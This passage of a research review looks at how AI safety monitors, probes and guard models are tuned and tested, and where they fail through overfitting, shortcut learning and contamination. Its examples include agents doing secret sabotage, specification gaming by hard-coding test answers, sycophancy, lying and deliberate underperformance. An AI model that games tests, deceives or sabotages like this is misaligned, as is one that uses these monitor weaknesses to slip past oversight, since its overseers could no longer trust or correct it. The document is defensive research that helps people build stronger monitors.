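Storf and colleagues compare prompt tuning to a game of whack-a-mole, because an instruction in a prompt applies to every transcript. If developers tell a monitor to be more suspicious of deleted files, it catches some sabotage that it used to miss but also becomes more suspicious of every agent that deletes temporary files. Telling it to excuse those agents then lets some saboteurs through. The researchers stopped refining the prompt after three rounds because new errors were cancelling out the fixes.

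They did not report how many transcripts changed from right to wrong, but Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted such changes on other tasks. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. On one task, deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay, tuning raised one model's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. But on 49 test questions, the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six. The other model's new prompt fixed eight and broke nine. Random variation probably explains only a little of this, since rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 questions from another task changed just one result.

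Mitra and Mahmud also tried telling the optimizer which answers its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. In a small trial on the hearsay task, this reduced the number of training answers that changed in each round from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy fell by about five points with or without the extra information.

A monitor's overall score can hide the same kind of trade. In a pilot, Storf and colleagues tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-source model, on all 2,000 synthetic transcripts. The sweep raised its test partial AUROC by 0.19, to about 0.91, and neither the heavier prompt methods nor fine-tuning (adjusting the model's weights) improved on that significantly. The monitors' overall scores were almost equal, but their scores in particular environments were not:

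| Monitor | Terminal work | Email and banking | Cloud settings | AI model code | Long office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.977 | 0.731 | 0.922 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Winner of the sweep | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Human refinement | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.788 | 0.739 |
| GEPA | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.737 | 0.826 |

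Compared with the sweep's winner, GEPA's prompt gained 0.05 on long office tasks and lost 0.09 on code that runs or evaluates AI models. Human refinement had the opposite effect. The paper regards the tuned monitors as essentially tied in each environment, but each column rests on between 800 and 1,500 transcripts, so a loss of 0.09 is probably more than noise. A company whose agents mostly do one kind of work could get quite different results from two prompts with the same overall score. (The Kimi scores are not comparable with those of the other models, because the pilot left out transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of the long office tasks.)

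### Tuning for a different measure

GEPA and MIPROv2 need a separate grade for each transcript, but partial AUROC can only be calculated for a whole dataset, so the researchers had the optimizers maximise classification accuracy at a cutoff of 5. A prompt can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a monitor gives every dangerous transcript an 8 and every harmless one a 6, it ranks them perfectly and has a partial AUROC of 1.0, but its accuracy at a cutoff of 5 is only 50% because it flags everything. The optimizer also gets no credit for lowering a harmless transcript's score from 10 to 7, even though harmless transcripts with very high scores are the ones that waste reviewers' time.

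Storf and colleagues doubt that this mismatch explains the plateau, because the sweep and human refinement selected prompts by partial AUROC and levelled off at a similar point. But the two clearest successes of heavier tuning, the significant gain on STRIDE and the 0.895 on Gloom, came from human refinement, as we would expect if the wrong measure was holding the optimizers back. The optimizers' small search budget may also have limited them, since the researchers used the "light" setting throughout.

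Fine-tuning Kimi led to a more drastic failure of the same kind. The training data gave every scheming transcript a score of 10 and every harmless one a score of 1. The researchers tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model's weights. At the two highest rates, the model fitted the training labels far more closely, but its partial AUROC on held-out synthetic transcripts peaked within about 20 steps and then dropped sharply. By step 80 at the highest rate, about 87% of its scores were either 1 or 10, so it could no longer rank transcripts finely enough to do well at low false positive rates.

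Distribution shift cannot explain this drop, because the held-out transcripts came from the same two pipelines as the training data. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since the labels rewarded extreme scores. Fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still improved the validation score reached 0.907 on the test set, matching the sweep. Storf and colleagues tried only two simple recipes and call the result a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do. The result is also little evidence of whether a classifier trained on one kind of misbehaviour would recognise another.

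### Long prompts and narrow rules

Heavily tuned prompts tend to accumulate special cases. One prompt that GEPA produced lists thirteen warning signs and then gives separate guidance for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment, although none of the five test environments is about content moderation or recruitment. The human-refined prompt that scored 0.895 has fewer than 100 words, but it also has narrow rules. One of its warning signs is biased data collection, which looks more like a feature of Gloom's scenarios than of scheming in general.

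Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, measured how accuracy on harder problems changes as prompts grow. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, such as working out the objects' order from clues, and tested them on puzzles with seven. With TextGrad, an established optimizer, the average prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351 over twelve steps. Accuracy on the seven-object puzzles hardly changed for most of that time and ended at 39.8%, below the 42.0% before tuning. The researchers' method, TextReg, discards corrections that seem to fit only one example. In a counting task, for instance, it would keep "list every item before counting" and discard a rule that tomatoes are vegetables. Its prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy.

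The ranking reversed on fresh puzzles with three objects, where TextGrad's prompts got about 91% right and TextReg's about 89%. So a developer who compared the two methods on held-out cases from the original source would have picked TextGrad, which did worse on harder cases. Prompt length doesn't fully explain the results, because a third optimizer, REVOLVE, wrote even shorter prompts than TextReg and reached only 43.9% on the seven-object puzzles. Most of the experiments also used small models, which may handle long prompts less well than the models companies use as monitors.

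Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (July 2026) reports the reverse exercise, starting with a long prompt and removing parts of it. One of Storf's co-authors works at Apollo. The prompt had about 281 lines and asked for a severity score from 1 to 10 for problems such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. Apollo ran the full prompt on 1,094 transcripts with three language models, and the scores differed from the reference labels by 0.98 points on average.

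| Part removed | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.25 |
| Explanation of each score from 1 to 10 | +0.08 |
| Worked example | +0.05 |
| Definition of the problem | −0.01 |
| Questions about the context | −0.02 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable cases | −0.03 |

Removing the definition, the context questions and the lists together added only 0.01 to the error, and Apollo estimates that changes of less than about 0.04 could be noise. Developers tend to build up lists like these as they work through a monitor's mistakes, but replacing them with an instruction to use judgement did not measurably increase the error. Rewriting the prompt to 45% of its original length added 0.04, while deleting sections to reach a similar length added 0.16 to 0.19.

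Removing the written reasoning was also the only single change that clearly worsened how the monitors ranked transcripts. Apollo had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these tests, and switching it back on recovered most of the loss. The importance of the scoring guide is less certain. The reference labels came from a group of language models that used the same guide, so a monitor without it will naturally agree with those labels less.

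### Overfitting or a plateau?

In a plateau, unlike in overfitting, the tuning score also stops rising. Storf and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which happened when they refined the best prompts from the sweep. Their text reports no significant improvement in scores on the synthetic data, which fits a plateau. However, a figure caption for human refinement on Gloom reports that these scores did improve, as they would with overfitting. In the Kimi pilot, the confidence intervals of all four tuned monitors overlap, which also fits a plateau.

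The falls in some test scores are better evidence that tuning did harm, but their cause is unclear. The test transcripts differ from the synthetic ones in length, setting and the models that produced them, so distribution shift alone could lower a prompt's score. Scoring the tuned prompts on a new batch of synthetic transcripts would help identify the cause. Lucky selection among the original prompts was probably a minor factor, because in a preliminary study the ranking of candidate prompts had stabilized by about 1,000 transcripts and their confidence intervals mostly no longer overlapped.

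The results also don't support a general rule that heavier tuning makes monitors worse. Human refinement of the single-sentence prompt raised the test score from 0.735 to 0.895, compared with at most 0.863 for the sweep on the same dataset. The 0.895 is the highest of many test scores, so the winner's curse probably inflates it somewhat. But the paper's intervals for other monitors on this kind of test data are only about ±0.01 to ±0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Together with the significant gain on STRIDE, this makes two cases in which careful human work beat the sweep.

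To test whether the synthetic data were limiting the monitors' performance, Storf and colleagues also ran a sweep and one round of human refinement on 1,000 separate transcripts from the real sandboxes. The resulting monitor scored 0.81 on the test set, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.83. They call this comparable to the best monitors tuned on synthetic data, though it was lower than both sweep results. They infer that distribution shift is not the only reason for the plateau, and suggest that monitors that see only an agent's actions may have a more general limit.

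But the search missed prompts that score well above 0.81 on this test set, so a better search could have scored higher. The 1,000 transcripts also covered only some of the five environments, so the monitor may itself have faced a distribution shift. The paper's advice is to collect varied prompts from several models and human experts, score them on synthetic data and keep the best. This gets most of the benefit with little effort, but developers with the resources to refine prompts carefully have some reason to do so.

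### How much of the gain survives on other tasks

Studies of prompt tuning outside monitoring have measured the gap between tuning and test scores more directly. Mitra and Mahmud found that, over the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set but 5.2 points on the test set, so about a third of the validation gain did not carry over. Their validation sets had at most 32 questions, and the optimizer had access to them. In a separate check with an earlier version of the optimizer, accuracy on the test questions was 95% when the optimizer was shown them and 73% when it was not.

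Gains can also carry over to new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve the citations in an AI agent's research reports. It had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks and by 0.079 on the test tasks. Two more runs also produced significant test gains, and the average test gain over the three runs was 0.107.

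Copied answers do not explain the gap. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, yet when the researchers ran the agent on those same questions, the new prompt improved the score by only 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing the prompt using only 24 tasks graded by an inconsistent LLM judge, and a rough calculation supports them. Based on the reported test results, the average change over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The best of six new prompts with independent errors would be overrated by about 1.3 standard errors, or 0.08, which is two-thirds of the gap of 0.123. The gap also varied widely between the three runs, from 0.034 to 0.160, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

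In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the feedback that GEPA received. Tuning raised the test score by 0.075 when GEPA received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but lowered it by 0.021 when GEPA received only an overall score. Each figure is an average of just two runs, but the result suggests an easy experiment for monitors. When a monitor misses a transcript, developers could tell the optimizer about the miss and also point to the step where the agent did harm. The STRIDE pipeline already records that step for its scheming transcripts.

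The starting prompt matters on other tasks too. In one run reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimizer SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the examples used for selection but lost 3.2 points on held-out questions. When the researchers instead started with a prompt they had already tuned by hand, SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits, and GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged. A strict rule for accepting changes kept performance flat where the prompt might otherwise have overfit.

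A prompt tuned on one language model can also make another perform worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared prompts for solving chess puzzles. The prompt that most improved the model it was tuned on made five of the seven other models worse, while a prompt tuned on a different model helped all seven. A company that moves its monitor to a newer language model should therefore measure its error rates again, even if the prompt and the traffic stay the same.

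## Do trained classifiers learn the danger or the dataset?

Developers can read a prompt and notice when it has picked up an odd rule, but they can't do this with a probe or a guard model, whose rules are in its weights. Suppose they train a classifier on 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 role-play prompts, all written to get a language model to ignore its safety training. A classifier that relied only on whether a text had a subject line would label every example correctly without having learned anything about danger. It would also score perfectly on a test set held out from the same 2,000 texts. In use, it would pass an email with a malicious instruction hidden in it and flag a teenager's fantasy game.

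Researchers call this shortcut learning. Neither more data nor a secret test set would expose the problem if it came from the same sources.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much testing on sources seen in training inflates the scores of probes that detect attacks on language models. The study used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material an AI agent reads) and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts were mostly chatbot requests and emails from the energy company Enron.

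Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and tested them in three ways. The first was five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. The probes had an AUROC of 0.996. The second test used the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, and the AUROC was 0.997. In both tests, the probes had been trained on other prompts from the same sources.

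The third method, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, removes that advantage:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then calculate one AUROC from all the scores.

Fomin did this with 17 datasets, after merging two that used the same password task. The AUROC fell to 0.912. In other words, a random attack scored below a random harmless prompt about 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. The loss varied a great deal between datasets:

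| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

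The two columns use somewhat different samples, so small differences mean little. The Enron row is close to the email example. A probe trained on Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained without them wrongly flagged 17.4%.

Probes on three other models also did worse on held-out datasets. AUROC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B and by about 16 points on two small Qwen models. It was hard to predict where a probe would fail. On InjecAgent, a held-out dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

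Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling scores from different probes, one for each held-out dataset. One probe's 0.3 may mean the same as another's 0.6, which can lower the pooled AUROC even if every probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Pooling can't explain the whole fall, because on BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables with hidden instructions, the probe's AUROC within the dataset was only about 0.66. The shifting scales would also be a problem for a company that wants to use one threshold everywhere. The Gate AI evaluation, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, tests for this problem by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate and checking how well it transfers to each held-out dataset.

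Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test, because a similar one may remain in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful information. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Is the gap an artefact of one-sided datasets?

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In these 11, anything that reveals a prompt's source also reveals its label, so one could object that Fomin built the shortcut into the benchmark. Real monitors might do better if their developers collected both kinds of prompt from each source.

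Fomin answers this by looking only at datasets that contain both classes. On five of these, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out of training than in cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Adding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises the average gap to 41.1 points.

This fully answers the objection only if Fomin also left the one-sided datasets out of the training data, which the paper does not specify. Something about the training does seem to have changed. If the averages are weighted by dataset size, a gap of 41.1 points implies that the probe got less than 10% of BIPIA right, compared with 63% in the main experiment. Training only on mixed datasets would explain this, because it would have removed the two other collections of hidden instructions.

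Fomin works for Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that existing defences are weaker than they look. The paper also compares its probes with Meta's guard models, often favourably. But the main result is unfavourable to Fomin's own probes, and the datasets and code are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Finding the shortcuts

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probes had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or chemistry. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero on a typical token.

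Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention of feature j is

r(j) = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w(j, without i) / w(j)

where w(j) is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on everything, and w(j, without i) is its weight when dataset i is missing. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight. One feature was active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, which would normally count in its favour, but it lost 97% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

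Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Low retention also doesn't always mean that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so even a feature that detected this real danger perfectly would lose much of its weight without Mosscap. Six of the 14 features on Llama depended on Mosscap. Retention can show that a feature's weight depends on one source, but someone still has to examine the feature to decide whether it makes sense.

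In another test, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% by guessing. The information needed for a shortcut is therefore easy to find, but this doesn't prove that the attack detectors use it. Some of that information is also legitimate for detecting attacks, because the datasets differ in the kinds of attack they contain.

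The most direct test was to remove the 14 suspected shortcuts. If they caused the gap, performance on held-out datasets should have improved. Instead, the average AUROC on mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features took over their role and does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also did little:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
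|---|---|
| Training the model to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

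The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on a set of injected emails and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset must therefore also carry information about danger, so a developer can't simply delete them.

### Harmless requests in an attacker's phrasing

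A more controlled way to look for shortcuts is to change a prompt's meaning but keep its form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these altered prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

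The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The probes learned a cruder distinction even though they had access to the activations of language models that could tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts from two of the harmful datasets were unsafe, the models correctly identified at least 96% of them.

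Probes trained on one of the harmful sets might also have labeled the rephrased prompts harmless because the wording was unfamiliar, whether or not the original phrasing had triggered them. These probes caught at most 7.5% of the attacks in HarmBench, so they seem to label nearly anything unfamiliar as harmless. Rephrasing the harmful prompts as well would have helped to separate these explanations. Training on just one harmful and one harmless source also makes shortcuts about as easy to learn as possible, so these results are closer to a worst case than Fomin's.

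If the model has information that the probe doesn't use, prompting the model may make that information easier to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate*, which Fomin wrote with a colleague at Zenity, appends a short instruction to the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model replies. With Llama, this raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets from 0.898 to 0.936.

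Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes called "A" and "B" gave almost as high an AUROC, 0.934. But at a false positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised the share of attacks caught by 20 points, while the meaningless labels lowered it by 8. A developer who chose between the two instructions by AUROC would have seen almost no difference. The paper also advises keeping the instruction broad, because wording tailored to one benchmark overfit in preliminary tests.

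### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so a fine-tuned monitor could learn a more general idea of danger than a linear probe. Yang and colleagues tested this with AutoMonitor-Bench, their set of 3,010 labelled responses that pairs each misbehaving response with a harmless counterpart. The set covers three kinds of misbehaviour: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a model gives up a correct answer because of a misleading cue; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing what the user wanted, such as hard-coding the expected answers so that a program passes its tests.

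They built a separate training set of 153,581 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on parts of it. Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate for that category from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false positive rate of 0.03, but raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on all the data still gave a miss rate of 0.70 for specification gaming in code, higher than before fine-tuning.

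These miss rates make it look as if training destroyed the monitor's ability to recognise gaming. The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest a different explanation, because they include the false alarms on the same task:

| Trained on | Gaming in code flagged | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 47% |
| Safety violations in code | 10% | 1% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 85% | 79% |

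The untrained monitor was barely better than guessing. It flagged almost nothing after training on safety violations and nearly everything after training on sycophancy. Both changes look largely like a shift in the threshold for flagging. If the suspicion levels of gaming and harmless code follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC was about 0.57 for the untrained monitor, 0.77 after training on safety violations and 0.56 after training on sycophancy. On this estimate, training on safety violations made the monitor better at ranking gaming above harmless code, even though its miss rate doubled.

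The estimate is rough because Yang and colleagues did not report AUROC and the 1% probably comes from only a few false alarms. Their conclusion that training generalises poorly is right for a monitor that answers only yes or no. A developer who kept the underlying scores might recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold, but would need some labelled examples of gaming to decide how far to lower it.

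### When training carries over

The best evidence that training can help on unfamiliar cases comes from *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to read a transcript and a written description of what to look for, then answer 1 or 0. They scored each transcript by the probability of a 1 and measured AUROC, so a shift in the threshold could not affect the result.

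The main test used transcripts from the sandbox experiments of Storf and colleagues, in which some agents carried out a secret harmful task. Martin and Roger trained one monitor on transcripts from two of the sandboxes and tested it on two others. They trained a second monitor on 50,000 synthetic conversations, in some of which a user wanted help with a cyberattack. The second monitor never trained on an agent transcript, but it improved on the untrained model by 75% as much as the first did.

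Cyberattack data also helped when the training set already included some agent transcripts. Scores were still rising when the cyberattack conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1, even though a model trained on that mix might be expected to detect only cyberattacks. Rewording the instructions, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, made no difference.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with danger. In another test, monitors had to spot reasoning traces in which a model secretly worked on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Training on film reviews, which Martin and Roger included as an unrelated task, helped a surprising amount. They attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poorly calibrated scores on that dataset, which any practice at classification might correct. On the agent transcripts, however, the cyberattack data helped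 more than film reviews or conversations about chemical weapons, so the subject of the training data also mattered.

When Martin and Roger trained a monitor on agent transcripts, they chose the learning rate by its effect on the agent test set. This is a small case of lucky selection, but it favours that monitor, so if anything it makes the 75% figure too low. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the experiments used one family of models and a handful of tasks.

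Trained monitors also learned shortcuts. A monitor trained on cyberattacks flagged chemical harm and misinformation even when its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. When asked "is the user French?" about similar conversations, it kept answering yes to the cyberattacks, a mistake the untrained model did not make. It had learned its task from the training data and was ignoring the prompt.

Further training on general instructions, done after the classification training, largely fixed both problems and reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of examples instead, the classification examples had little effect, because each one trains the model on a single token, while an ordinary response has about 4,000.

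### Why do the results differ?

Fomin compares a probe's performance on new datasets with its near-perfect score on familiar ones, whereas Martin and Roger compare a trained monitor with an untrained one. Training can improve a monitor's performance on new cases and still leave it far below its tuning score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which used synthetic training data, describes an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data as robust generalisation. Fomin's 0.912 on new datasets looks like a failure mainly because the probe scored 0.996 on familiar ones.

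The monitor's instructions may also affect what it learns. For every category, Yang and colleagues used the same general request to look for misbehaviour. If all the misbehaviour in training is insecure code, a model can reasonably learn that "misbehaviour" means insecure code. Martin and Roger wrote specific criteria for each task, so their monitors could learn to apply whatever criteria the prompt contained. The question about French users shows that they did not always do so. A linear probe has no instructions unless the developer adds some to the text it reads.

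Neither point explains the results of *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Roger also co-authored. The team got open models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma models to detect the lies, training on half the types of lie and testing on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting alone. The detectors ranked these cases poorly, so moving the threshold would not have helped. Combining more kinds of lies in training did not help either.

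Some of that failure may be due to the labels, since about a quarter of them changed when an LLM judge reviewed them. But Hopkins and colleagues also conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to do one task could recognise models that played chess badly on purpose, which also involves pretended inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies told in a role. Surface similarity may also explain why the cyberattack data worked so well, since conversations about hacking share a lot of vocabulary and subject matter with transcripts of agents weakening security controls.

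Fine-tuned monitors can still be worth building. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* tested monitors on six datasets unlike the training data. Its fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B detected scheming better than several smaller prompted models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger prompted models did better still, but cost more to run.

Holding out whole datasets gives developers a more realistic estimate of performance on new data than cross-validation, but they can still inflate this score by repeatedly using it to guide their choices. Fomin used accuracy on held-out datasets to choose which layer to read in each additional model, but the bias is probably small because there were only a few layers to choose from.

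## How well do monitors catch harms they were not tuned on?

A company that downloads a finished guard model can't leave a dataset out of its training, and usually can't tell which public benchmarks went into it. If the training data included the test prompts, or near copies of them, the test is contaminated and a high score may reflect memorisation. A score on an uncontaminated test can also mislead, because the test may cover only the kinds of harm that the developers trained on. A guard model might flag a new question about bombs because it resembles weapons questions in the training data, but miss an AI agent that lies about a failed command.

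### New prompts, lower scores

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. This is a drop of 57.2 percentage points, or 63% in relative terms, though the paper sometimes calls it a 57.2% drop.

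Accuracy counts both the harmful prompts a monitor flags and the harmless ones it passes, so it depends on the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of about 32 points without any memorisation. The last column of the table gives an estimated gap for harmful prompts alone. The estimate uses each model's overall error rates and assumes that the model handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as harmless prompts in general.

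| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 | 61 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 41 | 30 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 38 | 39 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 10 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |

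Qwen3Guard's gap remains, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's nearly disappears, because it missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. By that standard Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B comes first, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. A coin flip would also catch half of the harmful prompts, with no gap. In 11% of its responses, Granite answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in one case writing the fake news article that the prompt asked for.

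Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's fall, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Another explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Those from JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, ask openly for things like a phishing email, while many of the new ones present a request as academic research or a corporate security test. Some are arguably harmless, such as one that asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The guard models let through about 88% of the prompts in that category, and Young counts these as misses. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but a company might not want its monitor to flag a question like the one about household chemicals.

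*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides evidence against memorisation as the main cause of Qwen3Guard-8B's trouble with Young's prompts. It compared 33 monitors, partly on 1,100 plainly harmful prompts. About 420 of these came from public datasets, and the researchers wrote or generated the other 680. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the 1,100 and flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. Even if it caught every public prompt, it must have caught about 92% of the new ones, so it can recognise harmful requests that it has not memorised. Its trouble with Young's prompts probably has more to do with their indirect wording and doubtful labels.

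The scoring may also have contributed. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, and the catch rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if it is not counted. Young does not mention this label when describing the scoring, and it is likely to be most common on ambiguous prompts. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would have to write new prompts by the same method as the public ones, as others did with photographs for ImageNet.

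A score can also be too high even if no test case was in the training data. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the company Mistral caught 97% of the harmful prompts and ranked first by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had generated some of the test data, which made the researchers suspicious. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, the score fell to 94%, a drop of roughly nine points on the paraphrased prompts alone, while no other monitor's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues think that the monitor had picked up on statistical patterns in a related model's writing. The same problem could affect anyone who tunes a monitor on synthetic transcripts from the model family it runs on.

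### From a perfect score to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a more extreme collapse. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of harmful cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0. A small classifier called protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on 50 prompts the researchers had generated with a language model but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

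But the 50 prompts were new, so the classifier could not have memorised them word for word, although they may resemble well-known attacks. A simpler explanation is that the two sets test different tasks. The classifier detects prompt injection, and the 50 prompts included injections and jailbreaks. Despite the benchmark's name, the 200 JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests without jailbreaks, and half of them are harmful. A detector of hidden or overriding instructions would find none in these prompts. That fits the results, in which the classifier flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

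The F1 score of 0.000 also overstates the classifier's failure. The paper describes its F1 scores as the best over all thresholds, but flagging all 200 prompts would have given 0.667, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. The classifier's AUROC was 0.600, slightly better than guessing, so a lower threshold would have improved its F1 without making it useful for this task.

The researchers' own detector, GuardNet, is a clearer case of overfitting. They scored at least eight versions on the same 50 prompts. On those prompts, raising the final version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. On JailbreakBench, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.714, not far above the 0.667 that comes from flagging every prompt, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Some of this drop may also be due to the change in task, since the 50-prompt set tested for attacks as well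 as harmful content.

### Failures kept out of the training data

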